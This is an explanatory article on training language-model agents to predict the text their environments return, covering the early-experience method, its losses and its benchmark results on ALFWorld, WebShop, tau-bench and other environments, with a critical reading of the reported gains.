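# Implicit world modelling: training language-model agents to predict the outcomes of their actions

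## What is a world model, and what makes one implicit in a language agent?

A world model predicts what an action will do to an environment. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly reading text from an environment and replying with an action. Implicit world modelling trains such an agent to be its own world model by having it predict the text that the environment will return after each action. The same weights are used to make these predictions and to choose actions, so nobody has to build a separate simulator. Researchers hope that learning to predict consequences will help the agent choose better actions, even if it never writes out a prediction while carrying out a task. They have tried the idea in simulated households, web shops, customer-service desks and command-line terminals.

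### The agent loop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulated house in which an agent can act entirely through text. In one walkthrough, the task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists the room's contents, including a toilet, a countertop, two sink basins and six drawers. The agent opens a drawer and reads that it holds a candle. It goes to the countertop, reads that there are two cloths on it, and writes "take cloth 1 from countertop 1". It then receives the response "You pick up the cloth 1 from the countertop 1." The agent cleans the cloth at a sink basin and puts it in the bathtub basin, which completes the task and ends the episode.

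Each turn has a context, an action and an observation. The context $h_t$ is the task together with everything the agent has read and written so far. The action $a_t$ is what the agent writes now. The observation $o_{t+1}$ is the text that the environment returns, and it joins the context for the next turn. One recorded step $(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ is a transition, and a full run of such steps is a rollout. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model in its role of choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action given the context, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. After the agent reads what is on the countertop, a good policy puts most of its probability on taking a cloth and very little on opening another drawer.

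Policies make mistakes that they could avoid by predicting the outcomes of their actions. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on letting models write out reasoning between actions, includes a transcript of an agent without such reasoning in the same simulated house. The agent picks up a knife, goes to a countertop and tries to clean the knife with a sink it has not walked to. Then it wanders between countertops and tries the same thing again. In ALFWorld a failed action returns only the words "Nothing happens", so an agent that could predict this response would have a reason to go to the sink first.

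### State, observation and the transition function

The environment's state is everything that is true of it at a given moment, including what the agent cannot see. ALFWorld stores its state as a list of facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player is at the microwave, the microwave is closed, and a mug is inside it. Opening the microwave changes "closed" to "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In this example, a single next state has probability 1.

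The agent does not get to read that list. On arrival it reads that the microwave is closed, and the mug appears in the text only after the door opens. Even a perfect predictor that had only the agent's context could not be sure of the mug. The best it could do is spread its probability over the things a microwave might hold. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the general formula, which for one environment with a countable set of states comes down to

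$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s,\,s'} p(o_{t+1} \mid s')\; T(s' \mid s, a_t)\; p(s \mid h_t).$$

Read from right to left, the predictor estimates the present state from the context, then predicts how the action changes that state and what text the new state would produce. Each step can introduce errors, and the first is often the hardest.

The gap can also hide changes that have already happened. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state even though the terminal may print nothing informative. An agent trained to predict that output would learn to predict an almost empty line, and would learn about the deletion only if a later command revealed it.

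Researchers in this field often write "next state" when they mean the next observation. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave implicit world modelling for agents much of its present form, uses the symbols $s$ and $T$ but defines a state as the part of the environment's configuration that the agent can access, such as the contents of a web page.

### Predicting text one token at a time

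A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the preceding tokens. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights to make a target passage more probable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the target tokens.

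Suppose the target is "Nothing happens." and it splits into three tokens, the two words and the full stop. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02.$$

Multiplying the token probabilities first gives the same number, since the whole passage has probability 0.36 and $-\ln 0.36$ is also 1.02. A model that gave every token in the passage probability 1 would have a loss of zero. About two thirds of the loss here comes from the first token, "Nothing", which shows whether the action fails. The remaining tokens are easy to predict after it. Some papers divide the loss by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here and keeps long observations from outweighing short ones.

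Nothing in this procedure depends on who wrote the target. A rollout is one long text in which actions and observations alternate, and the person running the training decides which tokens count towards the loss. If the action tokens count, the model learns a policy. If the observation tokens count, it learns to predict the environment, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

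Zhu points out that the joint probability of an action and its outcome is the policy's probability of the action times the world model's probability of the outcome given that action. A single network can therefore learn both the policy and the world model by ordinary next-token prediction, with no new architecture.

### How a policy learns to act

Imitation learning is the simplest method. The agent is trained with a cross-entropy loss to reproduce the actions in rollouts collected from an expert, which may be a person, a program or a stronger model. Training on given target text like this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is stable and needs no reward. But, as Zhang and colleagues stress, the agent never sees what happens after actions the expert didn't take, and its own small mistakes soon lead it into situations the expert data does not cover.

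In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself and receives a task reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, usually only at the end of the episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, summarize most such algorithms with one loss, $-\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. This is the imitation loss applied to the agent's own actions, with each action weighted by its advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline.

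*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt at a task with a group of attempts at the same task. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts at the cloth task succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the standard form, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so opening the useless drawer is rewarded as much as washing the cloth. If all four attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group about which actions to prefer.

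The older algorithm PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares an action's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once the ratio of the two passes a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. In practice, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, PPO also trains a value function to estimate advantages. This second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation, which in a pass-or-fail task amounts to the chance of success. PPO can therefore give different steps of one rollout different credit. The critic takes up extra memory, and GRPO avoids holding this additional set of model weights, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning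 from Human Feedback* (2025).

Neither algorithm, in its usual form, trains on the environment's responses. *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to an agent that answers questions with a search engine, is typical. It masks the search results out of the loss, so only the tokens that the policy generated produce gradients. The agent still uses the results as context, but it gets no practice in predicting them. Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict such observations.

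### Where the world model can live

A world model can be a simulator written in ordinary code. ALFWorld states its rules in a planning language that defines when an action applies and which facts it changes. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) uses 40,000 lines of code to simulate a small text world in which heat flows between touching objects, simple circuits carry current and plants inherit traits from their parents. Such code reliably predicts what happens in its own world, but someone has to write it, and most websites and company databases don't come with a set of rules like this. Language models can now write some of these programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still counts the result as code, because running the program produces the next state.

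The second option is a separate language model that simulates the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines such a model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction history and the current action. In one of its examples, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out array sizes and memory use to predict the resulting out-of-memory error. An agent can practise in the simulated environment, or use the model to predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) lists extra computation while the agent works and a possible mismatch between the simulator and the policy as drawbacks. A second set of adapter weights, which are small trainable additions to a shared base model, also counts as a separate model if only the simulator uses it.

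In the third arrangement the policy's own weights learn to predict. Zhang and colleagues train the same parameters $\theta$ first to predict observations and then to choose actions. Lu and colleagues add a prediction loss during reinforcement learning. In both cases the trained agent reads its context and writes an action just as an ordinary policy would. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares the components that recent methods need. WebDreamer, a web agent that scores the predicted outcome of each candidate action, needs a policy, a world model and an evaluator, while the method of Lu and colleagues needs only the policy.

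### Two meanings of "implicit"

Zhang and colleagues call a world model implicit when it is stored in the policy's weights and there is no standalone simulator. This is the meaning that matters for training agents. It only describes how the training works, so experiments are needed to establish whether the policy uses its predictive knowledge when it picks an action.

"Implicit" is also used more loosely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, ask whether language models can be "implicit text-based world models", and the models they train are separate from the agent. They use "implicit" to mean that the environment's rules are stored in a network's weights instead of in code, so the term covers what Zhang and colleagues would call a separate simulator. Zhu, by contrast, reserves "implicit" for what a language model learns about the world from ordinary pretraining text, and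 calls any later training on interaction data "explicit", even when it trains the policy itself. Two papers with "implicit world model" in their titles may therefore have little in common, and the quickest way to compare them is to check which weights the prediction loss updates.

### Earlier work

Learning from predicted experience is much older than language models. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1991), an agent learns a model of its environment from real steps, then uses the model to generate imagined steps and learns from those too. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "World Models" (2018) brought the phrase back into wide use. They trained a neural network to compress the frames of a video game and predict the next compressed frame. In one game, they trained a small controller entirely inside those predictions before moving it to the real game. From 2023, researchers began to use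 language models as simulators for planners. RAP, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, prompted one language model both to propose reasoning steps and to predict the state each step would lead to, while a tree search chose among the paths. Both tasks used the same weights, but RAP did not train them. Work on world models in text has grown rapidly since 2025, according to Li and colleagues' survey.

### The test environments

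Ten environments recur in this research. Zhang and colleagues used the first eight below.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | What it reads back |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Find, clean, heat, cool or move objects in a simulated house | One or two short sentences |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out school science experiments, in 30 tasks on 10 topics | Descriptions of rooms, objects and instrument readings |
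| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a written request in a simulated online shop | Search results and product pages |
| WebArena-Lite | Complete tasks on working copies of shops, forums and content-management sites; a smaller selection from WebArena | Web pages as structured text |
| TravelPlanner | Draw up a multi-day itinerary that respects a budget and other constraints | Travel data and the state of the plan |
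| tau-bench | Serve a customer, played by a language model, while following company policy | Customer messages and database results |
| BFCLv3 | Call the right functions in the right order over several turns | Function outputs and error messages |
| SearchQA | Answer questions that take several searches to resolve | Retrieved passages |
| tau²-bench | Solve service problems in which the simulated customer can also operate tools | Customer messages and tool results |
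| Terminal-Bench | Complete technical jobs in a command-line terminal | Whatever the terminal prints |

Predicting the next observation is a very different task in each of these environments. ALFWorld has eleven kinds of action, each with one to three sentence patterns for the reply, so a model that has learned the patterns only has to predict whether the action succeeds and which objects appear. A WebArena page can contain hundreds of elements, most of them unrelated to the agent's last click. In SearchQA, the next observation depends on a document collection the agent has never seen, so a model can't predict what a particular passage contains just by learning how search works.

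## How is an agent trained to predict outcomes before it learns the task?

Zhang and colleagues start with recordings of an expert doing the task. At each point in a recording, the agent tries actions of its own and learns to predict the text that the environment returns. It then learns to copy the expert's actions. The training uses no task reward, so the method suits environments that don't provide one. For instance, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. The researchers call the data from the agent's own actions "early experience" and place the method between imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

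### The training procedure

The expert data consist of $N$ recorded steps, each pairing a context $h_i$ with the action $a_i$ that the expert took in it. The procedure has four stages.

1. At each $h_i$, sample $K$ alternative actions $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$, mostly from the model as it stands before training.
2. Execute each alternative in the environment and record the observation $o_i^j$ that follows.
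3. Train the model to predict each recorded observation from the context and the action.
4. Fine-tune the same model to reproduce the expert's actions.

Step 3 minimizes the prediction loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(o_i^j \mid h_i, a_i^j),$$

and step 4 minimizes the imitation loss over the same $N$ steps,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i).$$

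In the paper's notation, the first loss is $-\sum \log p_\theta(\text{next state} \mid \text{state}, \text{action})$. In most environments, the training examples also include the expert's action and its outcome.

Both losses update the same weights $\theta$, so step 4 starts from the weights trained in step 3 and turns them into a policy. The prediction dataset is often about ten times as large as the expert dataset, but the expert data come last, so the model finishes training on the task it will perform.

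An agent that trains on more data might improve just because it trains for longer. To rule this out, the researchers first found how many weight updates worked well for ordinary imitation learning in each environment. They then trained with implicit world modelling (IWM) for the same total number of updates, making one pass over the prediction data and using the remaining updates to train on expert actions.

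The customer-service benchmark tau-bench illustrates this rule. The imitation baseline makes six passes over 5,239 expert steps in batches of 16, which takes about 1,965 updates. Five alternatives per step give up to 26,195 predictions, and one pass over them takes about 1,637 updates. That leaves about 328 updates for imitation, enough for one pass over the expert data. The IWM agent still scored higher than the baseline, even though, if the researchers followed their rule exactly, it saw each expert action once rather than six times.

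The figures for ALFWorld, the simulated household, fit the rule less well. One pass over its 189,279 predictions in batches of 16 would take about 11,830 updates, while the baseline's two passes over 21,031 expert steps take about 2,629. Either the prediction stage covered only part of the data, or the IWM agent received more updates than the baseline. Even with equal updates, IWM takes more work than the baseline, because someone has to execute all the alternative actions first.

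### What the agent can learn from a failed action

One of the paper's ALFWorld examples has the task "put two book in bed". The agent has just arrived at desk 1, where it sees three books, a bowl, a mug and several other objects. The expert's next action is to take book 3. The paper lists three alternatives and their outcomes:

- "examine desk 1" returns "Nothing happens."
- "examine drawer 1" returns "Nothing happens."
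- "inventory" returns "You are not carrying anything."

An expert demonstration contains only the decision to take book 3. Imitation learning makes that action more likely and every other action less likely, whatever the others would have done. To see this, treat each action as a single choice with a score $z_b$, and let the policy's probabilities be the softmax of the scores. For any action $b$ that the expert did not take, the derivative of the imitation loss is

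$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}}}{\partial z_b} = \pi_\theta(b \mid h_i).$$

Training on a demonstrated action lowers the score of each alternative by an amount that depends only on that alternative's current probability. Suppose the demonstrated action is taking book 3, and the policy gives it probability 0.4, with 0.3 for taking book 2 and 0.3 for examining the desk. The update lowers the scores of the last two by the same amount, although taking book 2 would work just as well as taking book 3 and examining the desk would waste a turn. This example is simplified, since a real agent writes its actions token by token, but the demonstration still doesn't show which alternative is better.

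Prediction training distinguishes actions by their outcomes. After "examine desk 1", the model learns to put high probability on "Nothing happens." If the agent had tried to take book 2, the model would have learned to predict a line reporting that it had picked the book up. Predicting the empty inventory also requires the model to work out from the history that the agent has not picked anything up. The model needs the same fact to decide whether to take a book or carry one to the bed.

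Because the alternatives come mainly from the model itself, they also reveal mistakes that an expert would never make. In a tau-bench example, a customer gives a name and a postcode, and the expert calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The model instead calls `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, which does not exist, and the environment returns "Unknown action". The model learns from this rollout that its guess fails, which the expert's demonstration alone would not show.

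However, the prediction loss does not mark any of these outcomes as bad. A model could predict "Nothing happens." perfectly and still keep examining desks. Its preference for useful actions has to come from the expert data in the next stage or from its earlier training.

### Self-reflection

Zhang and colleagues also use the rollouts in another way, which they call self-reflection. They show the model the expert's action, a few alternatives and the outcome of each, and ask it to explain why the expert's action was better. They then remove the outcomes and train the model to write the explanation $c_i^j$ followed by the expert's action, given only the context:

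$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid h_i).$$

In one example, a shopper wants a shirt for under \$20. The expert clicks on a \$15 blue shirt, and the alternative is a \$30 red one. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the budget, a consideration that applies to other products too.

This target contains the judgement that prediction training lacks, but the model writes the explanation and can get it wrong. For WebArena-Lite's web tasks, the researchers discarded explanations that supported the wrong action or were otherwise poor, keeping only 3,190 examples from 7,044 expert steps. The agent also learns to write reasoning before it acts, which IWM does not require.

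### Results on eight environments

Zhang and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each cell below gives the scores for imitation learning alone, IWM and self-reflection, in that order. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, except for SearchQA, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

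| Environment | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.1 / 83.6 / 85.9 | 78.1 / 82.8 / 82.0 | 80.5 / 85.9 / 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 51.6 / 55.5 / 56.2 | 53.9 / 59.4 / 57.8 | 54.7 / 57.0 / 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 19.4 / 28.3 / 32.2 | 16.7 / 22.2 / 31.7 | 17.2 / 25.0 / 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | 21.3 / 25.3 / 29.3 | 26.7 / 29.3 / 32.0 | 16.0 / 20.0 / 20.0 |
| tau-bench | 24.3 / 26.1 / 28.7 | 33.9 / 38.7 / 39.5 | 35.9 / 40.8 / 41.7 |
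| SearchQA (F1) | 38.0 / 39.0 / 38.6 | 39.9 / 40.8 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 44.3 / 41.8 |
| WebShop | 41.8 / 60.2 / 52.7 | 51.6 / 56.2 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 58.6 / 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.1 / 8.5 / 7.3 | 4.2 / 7.3 / 6.1 | 4.9 / 8.5 / 8.5 |

IWM beats imitation learning in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The gains range from 0.9 points for Qwen on SearchQA to 18.4 points for the 3B Llama on WebShop. In the introduction to their October 2025 version, the researchers report an average gain of 9.6 points from early experience, but the gains in this table average 5.0 points for IWM and 6.5 for self-reflection.

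Imitation still accounts for most of the improvement. Before any training, the 3B Llama completed no WebShop tasks. Imitation alone raised its success rate to 41.8%, and the rate reached 60.2% when the model learned to predict outcomes before imitation. Every agent still performs poorly on WebArena-Lite. That benchmark has 165 tasks, so the 3B model's gain of 2.4 points amounts to about four more tasks.

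The researchers argue that prediction helps most where an environment responds consistently, and they cite WebShop as the main case. The evidence is mixed. Qwen gained only 4.6 points on WebShop, and all three models gained about 5 points on ALFWorld, whose rules are at least as regular. The gains differ partly because imitation left more failures to fix in some cases than in others. The 3B model's 5.5-point gain on ALFWorld removed a quarter of the failures that remained after imitation, and its much larger gain on WebShop removed just under a third.

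The SearchQA row somewhat understates the benefit because it covers only MuSiQue, the collection of questions that supplied the training data. IWM raised the three models' average F1 scores across all four test collections by 3.6, 2.0 and 2.6 points. But Qwen's score on HotpotQA, one of the other collections, fell from 52.1 to 51.3.

### Where prediction and self-reflection each do better

Self-reflection scores higher in 13 of the 24 combinations and IWM in nine, with two ties. Self-reflection scores higher with every model on TravelPlanner and tau-bench, where the agent has to stay within a budget or follow a company policy over many steps. Its largest lead is on ScienceWorld with the 8B Llama, 68.0 against 57.0. IWM scores at least as high with every model on WebArena-Lite, and higher with two of the three on WebShop.

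The TravelPlanner results help explain the difference. The benchmark checks itineraries against commonsense constraints and against hard constraints such as the traveller's budget, cuisine and room type. For the 3B Llama, IWM raised the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint from 27.8% to 44.4%, but the share that met every hard constraint fell from 46.1% to 42.8%. The latter fell similarly for the 8B Llama. Self-reflection improved both measures for all three models. This makes sense given the training targets, since predicting that a flight will leave \$1,226 of a \$1,700 budget is practice in tracking spending, while a self-reflection explanation can connect the remaining money to what the traveller asked for.

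On the web tasks, the agent more often has to know what a button or link will do, and the observations that follow a click show this. Self-reflection may also have been less effective on WebArena-Lite because the researchers had to discard many of the explanations there, though they did not test this.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The researchers also tested the trained agents out of domain in three environments. ALFWorld and SearchQA come with such tests. For BFCLv3, a benchmark of function calls, the agents trained only on the basic tasks and were tested on harder versions. In these, the agent must find the relevant facts among hundreds of files or records, lacks a function it needs, or gets a request in which the user leaves out a necessary detail.

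IWM beat imitation in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 14.8 points. The largest gain was for the 8B Llama on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where it scored 78.1% with IWM and 63.3% with imitation. On familiar tasks, it scored 85.9% with IWM and 80.5% with imitation. The 3B Llama gained only 3.1 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, less than on familiar ones, so IWM does not always help more on unfamiliar tasks.

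Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is strongest when the available tools or their arguments change. Their breakdown of BFCLv3 only partly supports this. When a needed function was missing, IWM beat imitation for all three models. Self-reflection beat imitation only for the 3B Llama, and with Qwen it scored 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for imitation and 10.7% for IWM. Self-reflection did better with long, cluttered data, where it raised the 8B Llama's score from 8.0% to 17.3% and IWM made no difference.

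### Reinforcement learning afterwards

Training can continue with reinforcement learning in environments that provide a reward. The researchers ran the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO on the finished agents in WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, with the same settings and number of steps for each starting point. Each cell below gives the score before and after GRPO. The SearchQA scores cover all four question collections.

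| Environment | Model | Imitation start | IWM start | Self-reflection start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama 3B | 41.8 → 82.0 | 60.2 → 92.2 | 52.7 → 89.8 |
| | Qwen 7B | 51.6 → 84.4 | 56.2 → 91.4 | 62.2 → 89.8 |
| | Llama 8B | 47.3 → 80.5 | 58.6 → 91.4 | 58.2 → 89.8 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3B | 78.1 → 92.2 | 83.6 → 97.7 | 85.9 → 99.2 |
| | Qwen 7B | 78.1 → 91.4 | 82.8 → 96.9 | 82.0 → 97.7 |
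| | Llama 8B | 80.5 → 93.8 | 85.9 → 97.7 | 85.2 → 98.5 |
| SearchQA (F1) | Llama 3B | 39.8 → 44.8 | 43.4 → 50.0 | 42.3 → 46.3 |
| | Qwen 7B | 44.8 → 48.6 | 46.8 → 51.1 | 48.4 → 51.4 |
| | Llama 8B | 45.4 → 47.1 | 48.0 → 49.8 | 48.0 → 51.0 |

After GRPO training, the agents that had learned to predict outcomes still outperformed the imitation-trained agents in all nine comparisons. On WebShop, the 3B Llama reached 92.2% starting from implicit world modelling (IWM) and 82.0% starting from imitation. GRPO narrowed that gap from 18.4 points to 10.2, but Qwen's gap on the same benchmark widened from 4.6 points to 7.0. Qwen's self-reflection version started 6 points ahead of its IWM version and finished slightly behind.

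Reward alone was a poor substitute for this preparation. The 8B Llama reached only 0.8% on WebShop when trained with GRPO and no earlier fine-tuning. GRPO learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and the untrained model had completed none of the tasks, so there was probably very little to compare. Qwen, which could already complete a few tasks, reached 64.8%.

The IWM agents score higher than imitation-trained agents after the same number of GRPO steps. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a higher ceiling after reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because an imitation-trained agent might catch up with more steps. A better result from the same amount of reinforcement learning is still useful, since running long tasks repeatedly is expensive.

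### Fewer demonstrations and larger models

Expert demonstrations are costly, so the researchers repeated the training of the 8B Llama with an eighth, a quarter and half of them. The slides that Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference give these success rates for WebShop:

| Share of demonstrations | Imitation | IWM | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 25.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| 1/4 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 54.7 |
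| 1/2 | 44.6 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| All | 45.3 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

The paper's text makes the stronger claim that early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations beats imitation on the full set. In these figures, only self-reflection does so, and narrowly. It does not beat the 47.3% that the main results give for full imitation. IWM needed half of the demonstrations to pass the full imitation score. It still clearly outperformed imitation at every data level, and its lead of 12.5 points with an eighth of the data was almost as large as with all of it.

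With fewer demonstrations, the agent also has fewer states from which to try alternative actions, so it collects less prediction data. When Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) used early experience as a baseline in *Counterfactual Distillation*, they trained on the agent's own rollouts and used no expert data. They report better results from their own method, in which the agent reflects on a mistake, chooses again, and then learns to make the revised choice without the reflection.

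Zhang and colleagues also trained two larger models on WebArena-Lite. A Llama with 70 billion parameters completed 13.3% of the tasks after imitation, 16.4% after IWM and 15.2% after self-reflection. For a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the figures were 12.7%, 17.6% and 15.8%. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of adapter weights in these models. The same adapters learned first to predict and then to act, so the world model was still part of the policy. IWM added 3.1 and 4.9 points over imitation, compared with 2.4 to 3.6 points for the three smaller models, which suggests that larger models can still learn from the rollouts. However, the 8B Llama with IWM completed fewer tasks (8.5%) than the 70B Llama with no training on the task (9.1%).

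### Alternatives that leave out the outcomes

The gains might have come from extra reasoning or from contrast with bad actions, rather than from the observations themselves. With the 8B Llama, the researchers tried three alternatives that don't use observed outcomes.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation, with longer reasoning at test time | 0.0 | 25.8 |
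| Imitation, with STaR-style explanations | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Imitation, with preference training (DPO) | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| IWM | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Longer reasoning badly hurt the imitation-trained agent's performance. Its expert data contained actions without explanations, and after training on them the model could no longer reason coherently at length. Its reasoning drifted and often ended in invalid actions. Longer reasoning slightly helped the untrained model, raising its ALFWorld score from 25.0% to 28.4%.

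STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model on explanations it wrote. In this test, the model wrote a reason for each expert action, and the researchers kept only the cases where its predicted action matched the expert's. The model never observed the results of alternative actions, so its reasons could include invented facts. The trained model scored lower than one trained by plain imitation in both environments. Self-reflection also trains on written explanations, but it bases them on observed results.

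Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, is the closest comparison to IWM. The researchers used the expert's action as the preferred response and the alternatives from the rollouts as the rejected ones, so DPO used the same alternative actions as IWM but not their outcomes. It improved on imitation by 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld, about half of what IWM gained, so some of IWM's benefit may come just from contrasting the expert's actions with alternatives. But DPO training collapsed within tens of updates in both environments, and these scores come from the best version before the collapse. A more stable form of preference training might have done better. DPO also treats every alternative as worse than the expert's action, so if the agent at the desk had proposed taking book 2, DPO would have trained it to reject a good action.

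### Why prediction might help a policy

Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict outcomes gives an agent "an internal sense of how its environment behaves", including which changes are common, what side effects actions have and how the environment responds to invalid actions. They expect this to make the agent more robust when it departs from the expert's actions. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they measured whether agents completed tasks, not how they made decisions.

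Such robustness matters because an agent that departs from the expert's path in 5% of its steps has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a departure ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). In most 20-step episodes, it ends up in a situation that the demonstrations do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

Learning to predict outcomes may help the model choose better actions because both tasks use the same weights. To predict that an action will return "Nothing happens.", the model has to represent where the agent is, what it is holding and whether the action can work there. Expert actions rarely fail, so if the model already represents whether an action is likely to fail, fine-tuning on expert data could teach it to avoid failing actions in general, not just which actions are correct in particular rooms. Without that representation, the model would have to learn to avoid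 failing actions from the demonstrations alone.

Each alternative action starts from a situation that the expert reached, and the rollout records what follows that single action. The agent learns what a mistake leads to but does not practise choosing the next action after one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods use short traces and leave longer chains of consequences as an open problem.

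*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some theoretical reason to connect competence with prediction. It proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the environment's full state, which most language agents cannot. It also leaves open the converse, which matters for the training method, of whether giving an agent a better world model will make it more capable.

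Experiments on puzzles give more direct support. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares ways of training models to solve 2×2 and 3×3 Rubik's cubes. Models that learned to model the cube's state, either before fine-tuning or alongside it, solved significantly more scrambles than models that were only fine-tuned, and the advantage remained after GRPO. But a cube is far easier to model than a website, because every move has one fixed result and nothing is hidden.

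Other explanations could also account for the agents' scores. The prediction stage familiarises a model with an environment's vocabulary and formatting, which could help even if the model learned nothing about consequences. Where the equal-update rule held, the model also made fewer passes over the expert actions and may have overfitted them less. Neither possibility can be dismissed, because Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* that agents kept most of their improvement on ALFWorld when the outcomes they trained on came from the wrong transitions. However, those agents learned through rewards or from a teacher model, not by the supervised procedure described here.

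## What interaction data is needed, and how accurate do the predictions become?

The prediction loss can use any transition, whether or not the action was good. Zhang and colleagues collected transitions by branching off from expert recordings, but an agent can also learn from its own attempts, from the rollouts that reinforcement learning produces anyway, or from large logs of other agents. Each source misses some situations the agent will meet.

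### Where the transitions come from

| Source | What it demands | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives tried from expert states | Expert recordings, a way to return to each recorded state, permission to take bad actions there | Situations more than one step off the expert's path |
| The untrained agent's own rollouts | An environment that can restart tasks and tolerate blunders | Late stages of tasks, which a weak agent rarely reaches |
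| Rollouts from reinforcement learning | A task reward and many full episodes | Actions that the current policy seldom takes |
| Very large interaction logs | Capable agents or people to produce them, and the computing power to train on them | Behaviour unlike that of the logged agents |

Branching from expert states has the strictest requirements for the environment. To try eight alternatives in one situation, a program has to return the environment to that situation eight times. In a text game with fixed rules, it can replay the expert's actions from the start. A live shop or a company database usually can't be reset this way, and an alternative action there might place an order or permanently delete a record. But branching shows the agent situations it could not reach alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the expert recordings as anchors for exploring "deep states". Before training, their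 8B Llama completed only 3.1% of ScienceWorld tasks, so it would seldom have seen how an experiment ends from its own attempts.

Collecting expert demonstrations can also require a reward, even though training on them does not. For tau-bench, the researchers ran a strong Llama model four times on each of 495 training tasks and kept only runs that earned the full reward, leaving 452 tasks. For SearchQA, they kept only runs that reached the correct answer.

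Collecting an agent's own rollouts requires neither an expert nor a way to return to earlier states. The agent attempts each task from the beginning, and every step yields a transition. These rollouts show what happens several steps after a mistake, which trying a single alternative action can't show. But a weak agent will mostly record the early stages of tasks.

Reinforcement learning already produces rollouts, so training a model to predict their observations takes no extra steps in the environment. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* introduces WM-PPO, which updates a separate world model after every round of rollouts. The initial ALFWorld model learned from 29,030 transitions produced by an early policy, which completed 27% of the evaluation games by the end of that stage. The researchers also tried freezing this initial model in a variant of WM-PPO that uses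 the predictions only to train the policy. After 36 rounds, the agent with the frozen model completed 76.3% of games, compared with 88.4% when the model kept learning. After 55 rounds, it completed 93.4%, compared with 91.4%. The older data seem to have slowed the agent's learning without lowering its final score, although the frozen version had only one training run.

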